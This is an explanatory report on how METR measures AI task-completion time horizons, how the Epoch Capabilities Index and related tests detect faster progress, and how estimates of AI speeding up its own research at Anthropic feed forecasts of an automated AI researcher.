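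METR timed its own staff on the shortest tasks. For the longer ones, it timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who had the same tools as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5. For the research problems, METR fixed the length at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score that people reached in about that time.

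Each agent then attempts each task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, so an agent that gets halfway through a research problem gets the same score as one that does nothing.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. It assumes that the probability of success p depends on the task's length t in this way:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the earlier example of saturation, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program searches for the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

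Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks once each, ten at each of four lengths:

| Human time | Tasks solved, out of 10 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 66% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 34% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 12% |

With logarithms to base 2, the best fit is h = 2 hours and β = 0.66. The model has a two-hour horizon even though none of the tasks takes two hours. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.66), or about half. The odds of success are therefore even at two hours, about 2 to 1 at one hour, and 4 to 1 at 28 minutes. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the model's 80% horizon is 28 minutes.

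A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. METR notes on its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task, because length is only one of the things that make a task hard for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

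### From two seconds to 27 hours

METR has changed its task collection twice. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged it to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced new, harder tasks in November 2026. The horizons below come from all three collections.

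| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Original |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | Original |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Version 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | Version 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours | Version 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Version 1.1 |
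| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | November 2026 |

METR dates GPT-3.5 from an earlier model in the series than the one behind ChatGPT.

Going from 2 seconds to 27 hours is a 48,600-fold increase, or about 15.6 doublings. They took 93 months, which is one doubling every 6 months. This figure is rough because the two ends of the series are hard to compare. GPT-2 couldn't run METR's agent software, so Kwa's team gave it zero on every task except the 66 shortest. Task lengths below about one minute also come from METR's staff answering single questions, while longer ones come from contractors doing whole tasks, and success rates jump where the two meet. Still, with 15.6 doublings, even a fivefold error in the total growth, in either direction, would only move the average doubling time to 5.2 or 7 months.

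Some of the growth came from models getting better at noticing their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and found that 12 had failed because the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. Of 32 failed runs by o1, two failed for this reason. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks o1 failed were harder.

Growth in recent years has been faster than the average:

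| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 7 months (212 days) | 3.3x |
| 2023 to late 2025, version 1.1 | 4.3 months (131 days) | 7x |
| 2024 to late 2025, version 1.1 | 2.9 months (89 days) | 17x |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10x |

The first two estimates have 95% intervals of 171 to 249 days and 107 to 161 days. The intervals don't overlap, but the estimates aren't independent, since both include the models from 2023 and 2024. It would take a statistical test to establish whether the growth rate has changed. Epoch AI finds a speed-up mostly in measures of programming and mathematics.

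A cruder check compares only two points, the best horizons in March 2025 (about an hour) and November 2026 (27 hours). The horizon doubled 4.75 times in those 20 months, or once every 4.2 months. That is slower than a doubling every 3.6 months but close to the rate since 2023.

### Where the trend leads by February 2029

The ten-year mark, 14 February 2029, is 26.8 months after the November update. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every d months, it would be 27 × 2^(26.8/d) hours on that date. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

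| Doubling time | Horizon at the ten-year mark | Reaches one working month | Reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4,700 hours (2.3 working years) | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4.3 months | 2,000 hours (1 working year) | Late October 2027 | February 2029 |
| 6 months | 600 hours (3.6 working months) | March 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 7 months | 380 hours (2.3 working months) | June 2028 | July 2030 |

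The same calculation also gives the doubling time needed to reach a given horizon by the ten-year mark. A working month requires a doubling about every 10 months, slower than any rate METR has reported. A working year requires one every 4.3 months, roughly the rate since 2023. Ten working years, or 20,000 hours, requires one every 2.8 months. METR measured a rate almost that fast for 2024 and 2025, but that rate would have to last for more than two further years.

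In 2025, Kwa's team forecast when models would be able to complete tasks that take people a month. Extending the long-run trend, they expected this between late 2028 and early 2031. Using the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025, they estimated a 50% chance that it would happen in 2027 or early 2028, which now looks more accurate.

These projections depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in November 2026 was half as long as METR estimated, every date in the table moves one doubling later, which is between 3.6 and 7 months. But if the doubling time is 7 months instead of 3.6, a working year arrives 21 months later. The extrapolation is therefore much more vulnerable to errors that affect long tasks differently from short ones than to errors that affect all models equally.

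### No agreed horizon for AGI

To turn these projections into a date for AGI, one has to decide what horizon would be long enough, and nobody has a good way to do that. Kwa and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both point out that an AI able to do everything experts can do would have an infinite horizon, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially before anyone builds such an AI. A horizon is infinite if the AI's success rate never falls below the chosen rate, however long the task, which doesn't require unlimited ability. An infinite horizon on METR's tasks alone wouldn't be enough for AGI, because the LEAP definition and TED-AI cover much more than software.

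Kwa's team picked one month because new employees often need weeks to learn how a company works before they are useful, so an AI that can do a month's work might be able to learn a job the way they do. A month is also long enough for a person to write a large application. The team calls this level of ability potentially transformative but doesn't equate it with AGI.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a much shorter horizon might be enough for very long projects, because long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. But in a month-long project to build an online shop, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system, and almost anything that takes years consists of smaller pieces. So if AI agents could consistently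 do 80-hour tasks, a team of them, with some acting as managers, might be able to make progress on projects of any size.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks dividing long projects into smaller tasks probably won't fully work. People on a long project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written plans don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without that understanding might take two months. But AI agents can cheaply write far more documentation than people would have the patience to write. Cotra's colleague has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. This would give a lower rating to projects that are long only because they have many separate parts.

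At any of the rates in the table, the 50% horizon passes 80 hours during 2027, though doing 80-hour tasks "consistently" would require a success rate much higher than 50%. Ten working years is 250 times as long as 80 hours. Growing from one to the other takes eight doublings, or 34 months at one every 4.3 months, which is more than the time left before the ten-year mark. People who agree on METR's data and the growth rate could therefore still disagree about whether the trend reaches AGI by February 2029, because they set different task lengths as the threshold.

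The AI Futures Project's 2025 model extended the horizon trend to the task length that the forecasters thought an AC would need. In August 2026, the project added a method that uses a threshold for coding uplift instead of task length. The forecasters still have to guess how much uplift an AC would need, but a company can observe how much faster its engineers work, whereas nobody can currently test an AI on a representative set of year-long tasks.

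### Few long tasks

METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Those tasks were long enough when the best horizon was an hour, but by early 2026 models could do so many of them that METR had little evidence of where the models started to fail. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When a model has so few failures, many different curves fit its results almost equally well, and they cross 50% success at very different task lengths.

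This is why the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is nearly 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. METR first estimated 14.5 hours, and by 5 March had lowered this to about 12 after correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

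The November update was meant to fix this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It also reports that models did worse on the open-ended tasks when the work called for judgment. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. If METR wanted two successful human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, it would need 3,200 hours of skilled work, which would cost about $460,000 at the $144 an hour that Kwa's team used for a software engineer. Only about half of the attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 study succeeded, so the total could approach $900,000. Tasks as long as the horizons projected for 2029 would also take too long to complete. An engineer who started a 4,700-hour task today, working 2,000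 hours a year, would finish in April 2029, two months after the ten-year mark. If the fastest trend in the table continues, METR will have to estimate human completion times for the longest tasks.

METR already relies on estimates of how long people take for many of its tasks. In version 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of all 228 tasks have lengths estimated by an expert, because METR had no usable human times for them.

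ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If all the human times are off by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest.

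ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for one bias that could affect the doubling time. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would finish them faster than typical engineers. METR would then have underestimated the lengths of the long tasks and the horizons of recent models, and the true growth would be faster than its estimate.

### The choice of tasks

Changing some of the tasks changes the results even when the method stays the same. Between the original collection and version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for early models and rose for recent ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it attributes to having no rigid rule for choosing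 them. It considers the new collection better overall.

Estimates for short periods are especially unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Five months later, METR estimated a doubling time since the start of 2024 of 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones.

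METR defends the trend by arguing that most errors affect all the models together. If a collection contains easy eight-hour tasks, every model that can attempt them gets a longer horizon, and the trend's slope changes less than its level. Kwa's team was therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler's results support this, but the change from 165 to 131 days is an example of an error that doesn't cancel out.

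Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, raise a different problem with METR's curve, which METR fitted by assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, METR's assumption is roughly right. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

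That matters for the 4.3-month doubling time, because GPT-4 started near the bottom of the flat stretch. The horizon doubled about 6.5 times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and roughly three of those doublings were between 4 and 30 minutes, so nearly half of the growth in that period was easier than it looks. But the models since March 2025 have all been above the flat stretch, and the crude two-point estimate for them is still one doubling every 4.2 months. The objection therefore weakens the evidence that growth sped up in 2023 and 2024 more than it weakens a projection from today's rate. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

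METR fits an exponential because it matched the 2019 to 2025 data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. This is a good reason not to fit a logistic curve, but it isn't evidence that task length has no ceiling.

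### A higher success rate

Employers wouldn't keep someone who failed at half of their assignments, so the 80% horizon is closer to what they would care about. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 15 minutes, compared with an hour at 50%. Kwa's team found that the 50% horizon was typically about 5 times as long as the 80% horizon, and that the two doubled every 212 and 213 days respectively. If that ratio still holds, the projection of 2,000 hours, which assumes a doubling every 4.3 months, falls to 400 hours at 80% success, and the 80% horizon would take another 10 months to reach a full working year.

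The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may have widened. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes, a 14-fold difference. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 220-fold and the 80% horizon only about 100-fold. However, the apparent widening could be noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's curves predict unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures if they all have the same steepness β, which would make the ratio between the two horizons the same for every model.

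METR doesn't report time horizons at a 99% success rate because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. It expects the trend at high success rates to be similar because the trends at 50% and 80% are. Some jobs need a success rate above 99%, and the data provide little evidence about them.

### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

The people METR times are new to the task, more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the code. This is one reason METR has never claimed that an eight-hour horizon lets AI take over jobs with an eight-hour day. When contractors tried to fix five real problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results were in line with the contractors' times. Five problems are a very small sample, but if the ratio holds generally, an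 AI with a 2,000-hour horizon could do tasks that take an experienced employee 110 to 400 hours. At 4.3-month doublings, the trend would need another 10 to 18 months to reach tasks that take that employee 2,000 hours.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel, uses up a limited resource or requires coordination in real time. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models improved just as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points in about two years. This suggests that messiness delays progress but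 doesn't stop it, at least within the range METR tested.

METR extended the method to other fields in July 2025 and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose some kind of office work has a horizon 100 times shorter than software, about 16 minutes today, and improves at the same rate. It would be 6.6 doublings behind, and at 4.3 months per doubling, AI would reach its present software horizon in that field in about 29 months, slightly after the ten-year mark. If AGI is defined as covering nearly every occupation, its arrival depends on the slowest fields, so a forecast based on software alone will probably be too early.

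Data from inside AI companies also show a gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed at three-quarters of the complex programming tasks for the software that runs models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

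*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is far larger. When Naam matches the models, the 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September 2026, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of 12 minutes.

The 26.7 hours comes from Ramez Naam's extrapolation, not from a METR measurement. The extrapolation converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into horizons. METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. If the 50% horizon is 5 to 14 times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about two to five hours, or 10 to 27 times OpenAI's internal figure. Much of the 133-fold gap therefore comes from the conversion, but at least a tenfold gap remains, and the contractors' times and the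 messiness scores both give reasons to expect one.

If the gap stays at 10x, real research work lags METR's tasks by 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at the rate since 2023. The horizon at the ten-year mark would then be about 200 hours instead of 2,000. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if the slower growth continues, the lag will keep growing and projections from METR's tasks will become less useful for predicting when AI can do a researcher's job.

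## Whether progress is speeding up, and AI's own part in it

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so faster growth in them might only mean that AI companies have worked harder on software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader because it combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A version of the ECI also provides the main public evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

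### How the ECI works

The index places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's ability can be compared directly with a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built to be comparable with the ECI:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the S-shaped curve from the earlier example of saturation, where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The added term, a, sets how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. A fitting program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

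Suppose benchmark A has difficulty 0, benchmark B has difficulty 3, and a is 1 for both. A model that scores 88% on A has an ability of 2, and a model that scores 50% on B has an ability of 3. The second model is stronger, even though the two never took the same test. As with the earlier links between MMLU, GPQA and FrontierMath, this comparison works only if some other models have taken both tests.

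These abilities have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On that scale, GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, about 162. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, a width equal to about half a year of progress at the recent rate.

The best score has risen at a roughly steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by about 31 points in the 2.2 years left until the ten-year mark. That is about the same as the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out two years later. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 was 20 points.

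The ECI is useful for comparing the pace of progress in different periods, but it can't measure how far models are from AGI. No ECI score stands for AGI, so nobody can say whether another 31 points would be enough. All the entries are AI models, so the scale doesn't show what a good tax lawyer or engineer would score. Benchmarks also leave out much of the work that the LEAP definition and TED-AI cover. The numbers are arbitrary too, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 1,000 to both everywhere would leave every prediction the same.

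### Epoch AI's test for a speed-up

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

| Curve | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
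| Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Jumps to a new level and a new constant pace |
| Straight line with at most one break | Changes once, at a date chosen by the fit |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
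| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

METR's time horizons are on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means they double at a steady rate, and an exponential curve on that scale means each doubling takes less time than the last.

A flexible curve can nearly always be made to fit past data, so Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curve and compared again, repeating this to the end of the data. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress, and the main conclusions held in all four.

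Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This is strong evidence of a speed-up, but the choice of where to divide the models benefited from hindsight, since nobody forecasting in early 2024 could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models.

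The cause is less certain than the speed-up. Epoch AI points out that developers made several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and found a smaller break in METR's horizons in October. Because so few models set records, the fitted date of a break can easily be wrong by several months.

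WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If that is right, some of the speed-up on the other three measures reflects what developers chose to train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The other three measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

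The test also doesn't settle the shape of the curve, because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Suppose the ECI's pace has risen gradually from 10.5 points a year in September 2024 to 17.5 in June 2026, which still averages 14. Halfway through, this curve and a straight line would be 1.5 points apart, less than the uncertainty in most of the scores, and six months after the end the gap would be little more than 2 points. By the ten-year mark, however, the line would have added 38 points to the June 2026 score and the curve 61.

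Some forecasters expected the faster pace to be temporary. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's January results, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable fraction of compute and could no longer grow as quickly. METR's November estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet.

Company revenue is another way to check for acceleration, without relying on benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from the mix of companies, since OpenAI has been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x. Combined growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate. If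 one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5x a year while another earns $1 billion and grows 10x, their total grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third.

### The feedback loop and its bottlenecks

Reasoning training can explain a faster pace since 2024, but AI's contribution to AI research could keep increasing it. Better models help researchers work faster, so they build still better models sooner, and those models help even more. The strength of this loop depends on how much of the research AI can speed up and on what else the research needs.

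Mostly, it needs chips. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but the tests run on computers that are always in short supply. If AI doubles what the researchers can do and the company has no more chips than before, twice as many experiments compete for the same machines. Economists often describe such a case with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts of METR's trend appeared earlier, suggests this version for AI research:

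research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the speed, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.46 (2^0.55). Doubling the speed through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa used this function to estimate how much faster research would run, given Anthropic's report that its staff were merging 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa first used a Cobb-Douglas function to model the researcher's own output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and get no help with anything else, 8 times the code multiplies their output by 8^0.5, or 2.83. With 2.83 as the input, Greenblatt's formula gives a 1.77-fold speedup in research.

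The first step assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa tried other assumptions, and the result stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1. In the extreme case, every piece of research needs a fixed ratio of code to other work. Even instant coding would then free only the half of a researcher's time spent coding, so code output could at most double. The eightfold increase rules that case out.

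A bigger problem is that 8 times the code may not mean 8 times the useful code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. AI may take more lines to do the same job, and researchers may ask for software they would never have bothered to write, such as a tool that diagrams every task in a project. Kwa calculates that if AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, and AI helps less with the most important code, researchers' output has only about doubled. His central guess is 2.5x, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

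Faster research still doesn't speed up the models' progress by the same factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that models also improve because training runs get larger, and better research ideas don't directly make them larger. In the rough figures from earlier, training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, for 15x in all. Progress at twice that pace would be 15 × 15, or 225x a year. If compute still grows only 5x, algorithms have to improve 45x a year, about 3.5 times as fast as before in orders of magnitude. Cotra's assumptions give a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3.

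Cotra then assumes that labour and compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, so labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up. A speed-up of 2x to 3x therefore takes 4x to 9x as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough conclusion is that if AI has doubled the pace of progress for several months, researchers may now be getting about 10 times as much done. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams lose time coordinating. The effect would be closer to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes.

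### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has since tried to measure the acceleration from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result.

METR's review took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, though METR didn't test those models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR knew when each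 model became available to most employees. That date matters more for the feedback loop than the release date, since a model can help with research for months before the public sees it.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The team was not unanimous, but based on everything it had seen, METR estimated a speedup of about 2x and said that 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it.

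Outsiders can roughly check the benchmark part with Epoch AI's independent scores. The best score among Anthropic's public models rose 20.4 points in the 19 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 12.9 points a year. It rose another 15.6 points in the eight months from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, or 22.4 a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. The ratio falls to 1.5 if the second period extends to late July, when Claude Opus 5 came out and did not beat Fable 5's score. The public data therefore support a speed-up at Anthropic, but its size depends a lot on the end date.

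METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4x when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', in which case Anthropic's scores alone are the better guide. METR doesn't decide between these explanations.

Progress could be speeding up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. But METR found that AI could not yet make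 highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

Outsiders can't check the 80% and have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need these to separate AI's contribution from other causes, or to judge how long the acceleration can last. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since a rival would like to know which methods worked.

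METR's only payment from Anthropic was free use of its models for the analysis, and METR kept control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. METR also depends on AI companies for future access, so it has some reason not to antagonise them.

Anthropic had been slightly more cautious, saying in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold if AI plausibly caused it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already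 crossed that threshold in July.

### Measured and reported speed-ups

METR has good reason not to rely on researchers' own sense of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They took 19% longer with AI, yet Kwa recounts that they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa thinks inexperience with the tools explains part of this mistake, and AI companies' staff have far more practice.

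The models are also very different now. Those developers used AI from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of an hour. In 2026 METR could no longer run the same kind of trial, because developers so strongly preferred working with AI that random assignment was impractical. Even a partial trial would have been misleading if developers withheld the tasks AI helped with most. METR instead surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who reported getting about twice as much done with AI.

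So the early trial no longer shows that AI slows programmers down, but it remains the best evidence that people misjudge their own speed. Similar caution applies to Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey, in which the median employee reported a 4x gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means AI is as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, including time spent in meetings and thinking. The article considers this very unlikely.

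In May, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing that could have affected the answers. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal polls put the gain at about 12x. This is close to the 10x that Cotra derived from the doubled pace of progress, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The two figures could easily agree by chance, since Cotra says 10x could be far too high or too low.

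### From a 1.7x acceleration to an automated researcher

METR's assessment persuaded the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward sharply. If progress is twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8 when the contributions are added, or 1.74 when they are multiplied. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7, then estimate in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive.

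| Method | What it extends | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Speed-ups that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing speed-up that comes with each extra point | July or December 2027 |
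| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only the simulations that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The research-taste method has two dates because one version uses single best guesses for its inputs and the other allows for uncertainty in them. It assumes that progress stays at its recent faster pace but doesn't speed up further. The labour-uplift and automation-level methods also leave out any extra speed-up from future automation, which could make their dates too late. But the labour-uplift method relies on staff self-reports, which could make its date too early.

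The method that uses ECI points depends on when AI began to help. Lifland and colleagues reason that each extra point must recently have brought a larger speed-up than the last, and they assume this trend continues. If the staff's reports of earlier gains are accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all the speed-up has come since then, so it must be rising faster, and the date moves up to July. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, and therefore SAR in 2027, but only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more hardware.

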